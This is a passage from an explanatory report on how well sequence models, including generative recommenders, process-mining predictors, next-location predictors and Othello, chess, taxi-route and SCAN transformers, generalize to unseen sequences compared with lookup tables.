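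TIGER almost never found a cold item. On reviews from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, it had a hit for 34% of histories when the targets were familiar and for none when they were cold. Its best result on cold items was 0.3%, on interactions from the Chinese social network Weibo, where its result on familiar items was 76%.

The Amazon results are less informative than the Sephora result because the training sets were tiny. For Sports, they contained 3, 69 and 904 histories in the three rounds, while Ding and colleagues had more than 35,000 users. Even on familiar items, TIGER scored only 1.4% on Sports. For Sephora, TIGER trained on 27,351 histories and still had no hits on cold items.

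Peng and colleagues then found that 59.5% of the cold items in Sports contained at least one token that no training item had, and that TIGER never recommended any of these items. In one Weibo dataset, every token of every cold item had occurred in training, but TIGER's top 20 still contained only about 0.09% of the cold targets. That share rose to 1.4% for items whose first three tokens had already occurred together in that order, but only 1% of the cold items met this condition.

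In a further experiment, Peng and colleagues gave TIGER the correct first two tokens of each item's code and let it complete the rest. On the same Weibo dataset, this raised the share of exactly correct codes from 12% to 75% for familiar items, but only from almost zero to 1.5% for cold items. TIGER can therefore start in the right general area and still miss a new item, because training has never made the rest of that item's code probable.

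Ranking the available items directly should help if the obstacle is generating the exact code. Peng and colleagues kept the part of TIGER that processes the history and scored each candidate by its tokens and its description. On Sports, Hit@20 for cold items rose from 0.02% to 1.4%, and the score for familiar items also improved. On the Weibo dataset, the score for cold items rose less, from 0.3% to 0.75%, and the score for familiar items fell from 76% to 33%.

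Generative recommenders can predict new items better when they write out titles than when they use codes. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, tested eight generative recommenders and two older models on toys, short videos and games. They trained the models on the first 90% of interactions by date and counted an item as cold if it appeared only after that. For toys, TIGER, which uses codes, had a Recall@10 (the share of the right items that made the top ten) of 7.1% for familiar items and 0.3% for cold ones. A model that writes out the product's title scored 4.2% and 3.1%. It also did better than TIGER on cold items for videos (1.2% against 0.4%) and games (2.1% against 0.4%), but did worse on familiar items in both.

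The reason is probably that a language model already knows something about the words in a new title, whereas a token such as 88 means only what training on the shop's data has taught it. Titles are less good at telling familiar products apart, since many products share the same words. (The toy dataset has only 133 cold items, so its exact figures are less certain than those for games, which has 2,417.)

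Zhang and colleagues also tried larger language models inside TIGER, which closed only a small part of the gap. Adding reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good rankings, slightly lowered the scores on cold items. New customers reduced accuracy much less than new products did. When the person was new but the items were familiar, TIGER's Recall@10 for toys fell from 7.1% to 5.3%. In terms of the earlier grades of novelty, a new prefix lowered the score by about a quarter and a new action lowered it by about 96%.

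How often cold items matter depends on the business and on how researchers prepare the data. Zhang and colleagues removed items with fewer than five interactions, which excludes many new items. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for Kuaishou, a large Chinese video app, where 33.69% of the items that the models had to predict were missing from the training data, but only 11.55% of the token patterns were. TIGER did better than SASRec on videos, advertisements and live streams, and slightly worse on products.

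The same comparison included general-purpose language models with no training on Kuaishou's data. Each model described a likely next item, and a search program found the closest matches. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a correct item among 64 suggestions in 1.43% of product cases, compared with 0.31% for SASRec and 0.21% for TIGER. For advertisements, the figures were 1.64% for GPT-5.4 and 7.65% for TIGER. General knowledge can evidently make up for missing records in some areas, but it can't replace knowledge of how a particular app's users behave.

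### Is an inferable choice also a predictable one?

The generalization label is a weak condition because it depends on knowing the answer, so the 84.7% of Sports cases that carry it are harder to predict than the label suggests. Once we know that the customer bought a lantern, we can search the record for a chain from stove to lantern. A recommender doesn't know the next purchase, so it has to choose among all the chains that start at the stove.

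Hundreds of items can be "inferable" for a list with ten places. Ding and colleagues kept the last two items of each history for validation and testing. The remaining Sports data contain about 190,000 transitions, or roughly ten leading out of each item. At that rate, two steps from the stove lead to around 100 items, and the three forms of second-order symmetry could add 300 more. This is a rough estimate, since popular items have many more connections and some chains lead to the same item.

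TIGER averages 0.0179 on the generalization cases. A right answer in the top ten scores at least 0.29, so TIGER listed the chosen item at most 6% of the time. That is far better than chance, as ten random items would include the right one about once in 1,800 cases. But the longer chains add very little to this average. TIGER scores 0.0499 when transitivity starts from the last item and 0.0023 when it starts from an item four steps back.

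We can't tell from these results how much of the remaining error is avoidable. Someone may buy a lantern because the old one broke, and no purchase history would show that. But some of the error does come from the training method, because ordinary next-item training evidently missed useful information in the histories. Kim and colleagues also trained their language model to name items that people often bought within a few steps of a given item, and to name items with similar descriptions. Accuracy rose by 40% on average for users whose next item was not on the list of recorded successors, compared with 16% for the others.

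Recorded choices are also an imperfect measure of success. In the Amazon data, a transition is a pair of consecutive reviews, and people may not review products in the order they bought them. Useful advice may also fail to match the record, especially when it involves an unseen transition. If a shop never showed lanterns to people who had just bought stoves, few of them will have bought a lantern next, so a recommender that suggests one will rarely be scored as correct.

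Kuaishou ran a ten-day live experiment in part of its local-services business, with 5% of traffic in the test group and 5% in the control group. *OneReason Technical Report* claims one of the largest business gains in that area. The company has an obvious interest in the result, and an overall gain could come entirely from better handling of familiar transitions. To find out, one would have to compare the two groups separately on suggestions that had previously followed the customer's last choice and on those that never had.

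## Do next-step predictors beat a lookup table on new sequences?

In most of the shopping data, fewer than one test case in ten repeated a recorded transition. In office work, by contrast, most cases follow a path that earlier cases have taken, so a table of past continuations already has an entry for most prefixes. Researchers have nevertheless built many neural networks to predict the next step of a help-desk ticket or a loan application. Whether these networks do more than the table depends on how they perform on prefixes that are not in it.

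### How much of the usual test is repetition

In 2023, Abb and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test sets in five logs that most papers in the field use. They split each log six times, five at random and once by date, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. They then calculated example leakage, the share of test prefixes that also occur in the training set, treating prefixes as identical if they had the same activities in the same order. Leakage was above 80% in every log and close to 100% in two.

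They also compared a lookup baseline with MPPN, a neural network that uses details such as the employee and the time as well as the activities. On the two logs with almost complete leakage, both were equally accurate. On the others, the network was more accurate by a few percentage points. That lead may not come from new prefixes, because the extra details may help the network choose between the known continuations of a familiar prefix. Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a baseline that uses the last two activities, and on many logs its accuracy was again very close to MPPN's.

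Offices do repeat the same sequences, so leakage of this kind isn't a fault in the data, but it hides differences between networks on new prefixes. If 80% of the prefixes are familiar and one network is ten percentage points better than another only on the unseen ones, its average is just two points higher.

### Why accuracy has a ceiling

On the help-desk log, leakage is almost 100%, yet Pfeiffer and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy below 80%, because cases with the same prefix can continue differently. If 60 of 100 such cases continue with D and 40 with E, a predictor that must name one activity can be right for at most 60 of them.

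Abb and colleagues calculate the ceiling for a whole log by predicting, for each prefix, the activity that followed it most often in the test set. The ceiling is the share of cases in which this prediction is correct.

This ceiling is only useful where prefixes repeat. If a prefix occurs once, its most common continuation is always the right one, so it counts as fully predictable. In BPI15, the number of distinct prefixes is about 84% of the total, so the ceiling would be at least that high however random the office's behaviour was. The ceiling also applies only to predictors given just the activities. If the choice between D and E depends on the sum of money, a model given the sum can do better.

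Accuracy can also fall without any change in the model. In an example from Pfeiffer and colleagues, D follows a prefix 450 times in training and E follows it 500 times. A model that has learned these proportions predicts E and is right 53% of the time. If E later becomes half as common, the same model is right only 36% of the time. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore prefer cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the activity that came next. A model scores 0 if it always gives the right activity a probability of 100%, and 0.69 if it always gives it 50%.

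### Tests with only unseen prefixes

Pfeiffer and colleagues then built tests without leakage. They wrote five artificial processes and generated 18 logs of 10,000 cases each. They split every log so that the test prefixes were new in one respect, with an easier and a harder log for each of nine kinds of novelty. The tests compared MPPN with an LSTM, a network that reads only the activities, one at a time, and carries a running summary forward.

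The table gives accuracy in the harder versions, first on familiar prefixes, then on unseen ones. Parallel steps are steps that can happen in any order, like the three checks in the insurance example.

| What is new in the test prefix | LSTM | MPPN |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parallel steps, predicting what comes after them | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Order of parallel steps, predicting the next of them | 56% → 53% | 58% → 48% |
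| Number of repeats, predicting what comes after them | 100% → 100% | 100% → 99% |
| Number of repeats, predicting within the loop | 92% → 92% | 92% → 91% |
| Two unknown activities | 89% → 75% | 100% → 56% |
| Known employee on a different activity | 89% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| Known price on a different activity | 51% → 51% | 96% → 94% |
| Unknown employee | 88% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
| Unknown price | 54% → 55% | 98% → 92% |

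Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude from these results that the models generalize well in almost all scenarios. The clear exception is the row with unknown activities. MPPN also loses some accuracy with unknown prices, and far more when several kinds of novelty coincide. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% in a test that combined a new order, new numbers of repeats, three unknown activities with unknown employees, and an unknown price. The LSTM, which ignores prices and employees, stayed at 75%.

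An unseen prefix can still be easy to continue, however. The study gives no lookup baseline for these tests, but we can partly work out what one would have scored. In the easier test of what follows a loop, cases run A, B, C, then D up to 25 times, then E, F, G, and the models have to predict F and G. Since F always follows E and G always follows F, a table that predicts each action from the one before it would also be right every time. Three activities follow the parallel steps in a fixed order, and the same table would get at least the last two right.

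The result for unknown activities looks worse by this standard. In that process, the fourth activity is D or E, depending on the price, and F, G and H then follow in order. A table of last actions would get those three right, which is 75% of the predictions, even if it always missed the choice between D and E. With two unknown activities, the LSTM scored 75%, and MPPN's 56% was well below the table. These results don't show an advantage over lookup, though Pfeiffer and colleagues call them remarkable given the scenario's difficulty.

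The lowest scores in the table are the best evidence for the networks. In the easier version of the parallel-steps test, five steps can occur in any of 120 orders. If all orders are equally likely, the highest possible accuracy is a quarter on the second step, a third on the third, half on the fourth, and 100% on the fifth, which averages 52%. The LSTM scored 52.6% on unseen prefixes. A table of last actions could reach only about 25%, and a table of the last two actions about 31%, because neither includes all the earlier actions.

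The LSTM's probabilities confirm that it tracked which steps had already occurred. After the unseen prefix A, B, C, E, it assigned each of the four remaining steps a probability between 22% and 30%, and a repeat of E 1%. After four of the five steps, it assigned the missing one 97%. MPPN was less accurate on the same test, at 49.5%. It also received employees, times and prices as inputs, which don't affect the order of steps in this process.

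### Unseen prefixes in real offices

Pfeiffer and colleagues used two real logs of loan applications, BPIC12 and BPIC17. They trained on the earlier half of each log and tested on the later half. Then they removed every test prefix that also occurred in training, which left a little over a fifth of the prefixes.

| Log and model | All test prefixes | Unseen prefixes only |
|---|---|---|
| BPIC12, LSTM | 84.6% | 81.5% |
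| BPIC12, MPPN | 83.1% | 72.2% |
| BPIC17, LSTM | 87.2% | 81.2% |
| BPIC17, MPPN | 91.2% | 82.7% |

The first column includes the unseen prefixes, so the difference between familiar and unseen ones is larger than it looks. MPPN's accuracy on BPIC17 works out to about 94% on familiar prefixes and 83% on unseen ones. Cross-entropy also rose more sharply than accuracy fell. On BPIC12, MPPN's cross-entropy rose from 0.45 to 0.89, which means the probability it typically gave to the activity that came next fell from about 64% to 41%.

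These are good scores for sequences that a model has never seen, and they rule out that the networks only recite whole prefixes. They don't show how well a lookup table would have done on the same sequences. An unseen prefix in a loan log usually ends in a pair of activities that has occurred many times, and the two-activity baseline was nearly as good as MPPN on many ordinary tests, but its score on the unseen prefixes alone is missing. The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy possible on these prefixes. They tend to be long and come from unusual applications, which may be harder for any method to predict.

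### Can a network produce the missing sequence?

In *Can recurrent neural networks learn process model structure?*, Peeperkorn, vanden Broucke and De Weerdt (2022) tested whether an LSTM could generate a sequence left out of its training data. They wrote artificial processes for which they could list every permitted sequence, and generated logs with an average of 100 cases per sequence. For each sequence, they removed all its cases, trained an LSTM on the rest, and used it to generate a new log by sampling one step at a time from its predicted probabilities. The generalization score is the number of times the removed sequence appeared in the new log, divided by the number of cases removed and capped at 1.

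The results depended heavily on regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Here, it penalizes large weights and switches off a random 40% of the LSTM's outputs at each training step.

| Process | Permitted sequences | Score without regularization | Score with regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five parallel steps | 120 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Two parallel branches of four and five steps | 126 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
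| A late choice that depends on an early one | 128 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Independent choices | 128 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| One or both of two steps, three times | 64 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Loops | 27 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

In eleven further processes, which a program generated at random, the scores rose from between 0.07 and 0.34 to between 0.58 and 0.79.

Peeperkorn and colleagues chose the weaker settings in the usual way, by accuracy on randomly held-out prefixes, and regularization slightly lowered that accuracy on average. Nearly all of those prefixes also occurred in training, so this test favored the networks that memorized most closely. They found the better settings by scoring networks on eight of the sequences missing from the log. As they acknowledge, nobody can do that in practice, because it requires knowing the missing sequences. But they ran this search only on the first process, and the same settings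 then helped in all the others.

A score of zero is less clearly a failure, because an order missing from a large log may well be forbidden, as in the insurance example. If the five parallel steps are numbered 1 to 5 and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 is missing, the training log contains about 100 cases that begin 1, 2, 3, and all of them continue with 5. If 4 and 5 were equally likely at that point, the chance of this would be about one in 10³⁰. The regularized network gives more weight to the general pattern, which is right in this experiment because the researchers removed the order themselves.

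Regularization also made the networks produce more forbidden sequences. With five parallel steps, it lowered the share of distinct sequences in the generated log that were permitted from 98% to 59%. Each forbidden sequence was rare, and together they made up at most 6% of the generated cases.

Scores fell further when more sequences were removed. In an earlier version of the work, *Can deep neural networks learn process model structure?* (2022), removing 20% of the sequences instead of a single sequence lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.89 for independent choices and from 0.91 to 0.85 for the late choice that depends on an early one.

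Pfeiffer and colleagues see no contradiction between these findings and their own, since predicting one step after an unseen prefix is easier than generating a whole unseen sequence, where every sampled step must be correct. Their networks were also small and regularized, with between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters in the single-scenario tests, so they resemble the networks that produced the better half of the 2022 results.

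### Travel: familiar trips and new ones

People's trips also form sequences, and the next place a person visits is often one they have visited before. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) tested five neural predictors on three datasets of social network check-ins and two of taxi journeys. The lookup-table baseline was a Markov chain, which is a table of how often each place followed each other place.

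They sorted the test trips by overlap with the training data. One of their measures counts the places that a test trip and a training trip visit in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides by the length of the test trip. Each test trip's overlap is its highest score against any training trip. The next table shows how often the top five suggestions included the right place, for the Markov chain and for STAN, the neural predictor with the best overall score in every dataset.

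| Dataset | Overlap up to 20%: Markov / STAN | Overlap above 80%: Markov / STAN | All trips: Markov / STAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla check-ins | 1% / 5% | 84% / 89% | 13% / 19% |
| New York check-ins | 10% / 19% | 99% / 93% | 25% / 26% |
| Tokyo check-ins | 10% / 13% | 72% / 72% | 22% / 23% |
| Porto taxis | 27% / 33% | 41% / 68% | 31% / 45% |
| San Francisco taxis | 19% / 22% | 51% / 57% | 24% / 31% |

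For check-ins, familiarity matters far more than the choice of predictor. In New York, STAN's advantage on the newest trips nearly disappears when results are averaged over all trips.

Luca and colleagues' detailed results are more mixed than their statement that the neural predictors do even worse than the Markov chain on new trips. By the measure in the table, STAN does better than the chain on the least familiar trips in all five datasets, and only the simplest neural predictor does worse than the chain, in one dataset. By a measure that ignores the order of places, all five neural predictors do worse than the chain on Porto taxis, and several do worse on check-ins.

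To address this, they re-ranked the suggestions using known regularities of travel, such as people's preference for short distances. The largest relative improvement on unfamiliar trips was 96%, but that was a rise from 2.6% to 5.1%.

Part of the difference in scores between the overlap bands also comes from how the trips were sorted. The overlap measure covers the whole test trip, including the places to be predicted, so a low-overlap trip is, by definition, partly one that past trips predict badly.

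### Whose record to look in

A better table can do much of what a network does for unfamiliar trips. Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2024), in *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility*, used phone location data from Boston, Seattle and New York. They built one table of each person's own moves between map squares and another of everyone's moves, and combined them:

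M = (1 − S) × I + S × C

I is the probability of a destination in the person's own table, C is its probability in the collective table, and S measures how unpredictable the person is from the current place, from 0 to 1. Suppose someone's record contains four places, and from the office they went home nine times out of ten and to the gym once. S is then about 0.23, so their own table gets 77% of the weight. If they have never left from this place before, S is 1 and the prediction uses only the collective table.

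Over all test trips, a recurrent neural network was only 1% to 2% better than this mixture in relative terms. On trips with less than 20% overlap, the person's own table was never right, while the collective table had the right square among its top five about 40% of the time. The network also did poorly on these trips. The collective table alone beat the mixture on them, because S measures how regular a person has been in the past and doesn't predict whether the current trip will be an exception.

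The individual tables also lost more accuracy than the collective table when the pandemic changed people's routines in 2020. In New York, the accuracy of the individual tables fell from 48% in March and April to 29% in July and August. The collective table fell from 54% to 52%, and the mixture from 66% to 57%. Other people in the city have often already made a transition that is new for one person, and this remained true when individual routines broke down.

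More recent systems still depend heavily on repetition. *Beyond Long-Tail POIs* (2026) reports that predictors based on language models mostly suggest places that already appear in the person's recent check-ins. On two datasets, the best of these predictors nearly matched the strongest rival when only the first suggestion counted, but it fell further behind when the top 20 counted. The paper's own system was designed for rare transitions, yet its largest improvement came from a component that scores possible revisits.

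### When a network adds something

For the five parallel office steps, a simple lookup table would match the LSTM if it listed what followed each set of completed steps, whatever their order. An analyst who knows that the order doesn't matter could build this table easily, but the LSTM learned to group prefixes this way from examples. For travel, Bontorin and colleagues supplied the useful grouping themselves by pooling everyone's trips, and a neural network then added little on average.

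A network is therefore most likely to beat a table when the next step depends on something in the history that the table leaves out, and the training data contain many examples of that dependence. This was true of prices in the artificial office, where MPPN chose correctly between D and E for 94% of the new combinations of activity and price, while the LSTM, which isn't given prices, did no better than chance. When the activity itself is unknown, there are no examples to learn from, and a table of last actions did at least as well as a network.

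Real logs contain both situations in unknown proportions. To find out whether a network is worth having in a particular office, one would test it only on unseen prefixes and compare it with three lookup tables, keyed by the last action, the last two actions and the set of completed steps respectively.

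## Do sequence models learn the rules, or only the sequences?

Games, street maps and small artificial languages have exact rules, so a program can check every step a model predicts, even in sequences that researchers kept out of the training data. Researchers can rarely determine what should follow an unseen prefix in office logs or shopping records, because nobody has written down all the rules behind them.

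These checks can measure whether a network makes legal moves, whether it makes good moves, or whether it has a coherent model of the world. For a taxi in a city, a legal move is a turn into a street that exists, and a good move also helps the taxi reach its destination. A coherent model of the city makes consistent predictions whichever route the taxi took to its current corner, because the same streets are open from there. A network can be almost perfect at legal moves and poor at the other two.

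### Othello without one of its openings

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs on it. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal can depend on moves made much earlier.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, a neural network that can use all earlier steps to predict the next one, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played, with an arbitrary code for each of the 60 playable squares and no information about the rules or the shape of the board. In games held back from training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

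Most of the prefixes in that test were probably new already. If each turn has five legal moves, there are 5¹¹, or about 49 million, possible sequences of eleven moves, and a game can last 60 moves. To rule out overlap, Li and colleagues trained the network again on 20 million games in which Black never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Even if games that opened with C5 made up just a quarter of the test and contained every error, their error rate would be 0.08%.

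Memorizing prefixes can't explain this result. No training game begins with C5, so a table of prefixes from those games would have no entry for any prefix of a game that does. A table that used only the last move would also do badly, because the legal squares depend on all the other discs as well.

The test is easier than the removal of a quarter of all games suggests, because Othello's starting position is symmetrical. If we swap the row and column of every square, C5 becomes E3, and every game that opens with C5 becomes a legal game that opens with E3. The other two openings are also equivalent by symmetry. So any position in the withheld games can also arise in the remaining games, though perhaps in a different orientation. The network couldn't use this symmetry without first learning how the 60 codes fit together on a board, so memory still doesn't explain its success. But it only had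 to handle new sequences of a familiar kind. C5 also appears in training as a later move, and Li and colleagues note that different sequences can lead to the same board, so training may have included some of the boards in the test.

To test whether the network represents the board, they also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. They then altered the activity so that the probe would classify one disc as a different colour, and the network's predicted moves shifted towards those that are legal on the altered board. This is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because it shows that the network uses the board information to predict moves.

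### What expert games leave out

Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on real games from a collection of about 140,000. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time on held-back games from the same collection. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) tested this copy on 1,000 games of random legal moves. These games are out-of-distribution because the moves were not chosen to win.

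It predicted a legal move 95% of the time on average, about as often as on real games. Its accuracy was below average from about the 10th move to the 30th, and after 15 moves only 88% of its predictions were legal. Rohekar and colleagues suggest that memorized patterns may be enough in the opening, when there are few possibilities. Legal moves also become fewer towards the end, as the board fills up.

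The two copies had very different training data. Good players ignore most legal moves, so a network trained to imitate them encounters few of the positions that follow a bad move. It can also do fairly well by learning which moves are popular in which situations, without learning exactly which are legal. The random games included good and bad moves alike, and there were well over a hundred times as many of them.

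How often a model predicts legal moves depends heavily on the number of games it is trained on. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on collections of different sizes. When trained on random games, a GPT-2 network with no earlier language training made 26.8% illegal predictions after 20,000 games, 10.4% after two million and under 0.1% after the full set. With real games, the figures were 17.7% after 20,000 and 5.6% after the full collection. Random games gave worse results at equal numbers, but each network was tested on its own kind of game, and popular moves are easier to learn. Random games led to near-perfect legality only in very large numbers, and neither study had 20 million expert games for comparison.

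### Legal moves and good moves in chess

Training on random games doesn't teach an Othello network to play well. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tests both the legality and the quality of a network's moves. Its transformer has 270 million parameters and was trained on about 525 million chess positions, each paired with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. The transformer picks a move without searching, and its choice isn't restricted to legal moves. It receives the current board instead of the list of moves, so it doesn't have to keep track of the game as the Othello network does. The tests therefore use new positions rather than new prefixes.

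Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can happen in ordinary chess when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, some from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row at the start, and others artificial, with 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

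| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with removed piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

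Mészáros and colleagues call all but the first two rows out-of-distribution. By the stricter definition, the Chess960 and artificial positions are out-of-distribution because they come from a different process. The positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops don't meet that definition, since they come from the same games as the rest and are just absent from the training data.

Legality falls only slightly as the positions become stranger, but agreement with Stockfish falls sharply. Part of that drop comes from the measure, because a puzzle is designed to have a single good move, while a starting position has many. Mészáros and colleagues note that both programs avoid moving a pawn one square at the start, which leaves about 12 moves. A random choice among 12 would match Stockfish's top move 8% of the time and fall among its top ten 83% of the time. The network matches the top move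 22.7% of the time, well above chance, but its top-ten rate of 88.8% is barely above chance.

In the puzzles with removed piece combinations, all four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which can't move because that would expose its own king. The board contained a pinned piece in 342 of these puzzles, so the error rate was about 1.2% in those and zero in the rest.

Whole games show the loss of quality more clearly. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments against the five weakest settings of Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 on a scale that goes up to 20. In standard chess, the transformer came third of six, just behind level 3. In Chess960, it came fifth, ahead of only level 0. Against level 2, its rating went from 115 points ahead to 124 points behind, so its share of the points in their games fell from about two thirds to about one third. Yet 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 were legal, compared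 with 99.9% in standard chess. Its play weakened even though Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, which meant the transformer didn't have to play from the strangest positions.

In a variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The transformer made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last, with 107 wins in 500 games. Its opponent was a version of Stockfish built for such variants, which searches for moves that serve the new goal, whereas the transformer had only learned to imitate moves chosen for the goal of ordinary chess.

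On Lichess, a public chess site, the transformer's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). This doesn't prove that it played equally well in both, because a rating measures a player's strength relative to its opponents. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorized openings, which are useless in Chess960.

### Does a legal next step prove a coherent model?

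A program can almost always make legal moves without knowing anything about the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

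Predicting further ahead is harder. The network that Yuan and Søgaard trained on the full set of random Othello games predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when it had to produce one move, but 5.2% of the time when it had to produce two in a row.

Vafa and colleagues base their own tests on a theorem that, in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, two prefixes lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. A coherent model should therefore accept the same set of continuations after any two prefixes that reach the same state, and different sets after prefixes that reach different states.

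They applied this to taxi routes in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks to predict the turns between a starting point and a destination. For starting points and destinations that had not been paired in training, the transformer trained on shortest routes produced a valid route 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

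For the same-state test, Vafa and colleagues took two routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. They had the transformer generate 30 continuations of the first route, then checked whether it gave every step in them a probability above 1% when they followed the second route instead. The test is strict because a pair failed if any continuation did, so a 2% chance of failure per continuation would fail a pair 45% of the time. The random-walk version of the transformer scored 50% and the shortest-route version scored 10%.

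They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk version's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the transformer's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the transformer was not just making occasional mistakes while following a good map.

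As a practical test, Vafa and colleagues forced the transformer to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal one and let it continue. They did the same with the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The table shows how many routes or games stayed legal to the end.

| Training data | Same-state test | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% of steps | 50% of steps |
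|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random taxi walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Real Othello games | 0% | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
| Random Othello games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

The 1% column makes the networks that learned from expert games and shortest routes look better than they are. At that rate, a 60-move Othello game has a 55% chance of having no replaced moves. If all of those games stayed legal, only about a quarter of the others did. The near-total failure at higher replacement rates is also consistent with the 95% legality that Rohekar and colleagues found for the same network, because a 95% chance of a legal move at each step gives only a 5% chance of 60 legal moves in a row.

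Shortest routes and expert games both lack examples of what to do after a bad move. The random-walk version also had far more training examples than the shortest-route version, 91 million compared with 2.9 million, but quantity is probably not the main reason for its success. Vafa and colleagues trained a third version on 31 million routes that were nearly the shortest, and it did no better than the shortest-route version. With detours at 1% of steps, only 52% of the third version's routes were valid.

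### A good map, badly read

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute the conclusion about the random-walk version. They examined its internal activity and found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the pattern identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. When they replaced one intersection's pattern with another's, the transformer chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection's pattern. They could also predict the next intersection from the activity and a given turn with 89% accuracy.

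Beckmann and colleagues think the transformer fails because it loses track of where it is on this map. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a limited number of internal dimensions, so they interfere with each other. The interference does the most harm when a ride is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training. Training rides typically started nine moves from their destination, but the pairs of places used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. In the same-state test, the transformer had the right position after both routes in all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed. The errors arose later, during the continuations.

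To test their explanation, they strengthened the correct position in the transformer's activity after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the same-state test rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their explanation, but a good part of the failures remained. Knowing that the route planner's internal map is accurate would also be of little use to someone relying on it if the planner still loses track of its position on long or unusual rides.

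Their results for the shortest-route version agree with the original conclusion. Only 12.7% of intersections met the same 90% standard, and the method for predicting the next intersection worked 23.5% of the time, so the version that found the best routes had a much less accurate map. Vafa and colleagues' own probe located the taxi correctly 91% of the time for this version, but it averaged over test examples and used a different method, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

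Beckmann and colleagues also found that separate parts of the transformer's activity favour turns that exist at the current intersection and turns towards the destination. Without the second part, the turns remained legal but the taxi often failed to reach distant destinations. Intersections with the same legal turns also tend to have similar patterns of activity, so when the transformer confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. This helps to explain how close to 100% of next turns can be legal even when the transformer has the wrong position.

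### New combinations of known commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network must translate a command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump thrice" becomes three jumps. Each command has only one right answer, whereas games and streets usually allow several legal continuations. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and held back different kinds of command for testing. The table gives the best network's score for each kind.

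| Commands held back for testing | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The first score does not prove compositional generalization, because a random split leaves the parts of almost every test command in the training data. The networks needed surprisingly little data, reaching 93% after training on 4% of the commands, but even a smaller training set contains these parts. Lake and Baroni found that with only 2% of the commands in training, every test command without "and" or "after", whether alone or within a longer command, also occurred in the training data, eight times on average.

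"Turn left" and "jump" differ because the network sees a left turn in the answers to many commands, such as "walk left", but sees a jump only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni measured how similar the network's internal vectors for different commands were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but "jump" and "run" scored only 0.15. Because nothing linked "jump" to the other verbs, the network couldn't apply what it had learned about "run twice" to "jump twice".

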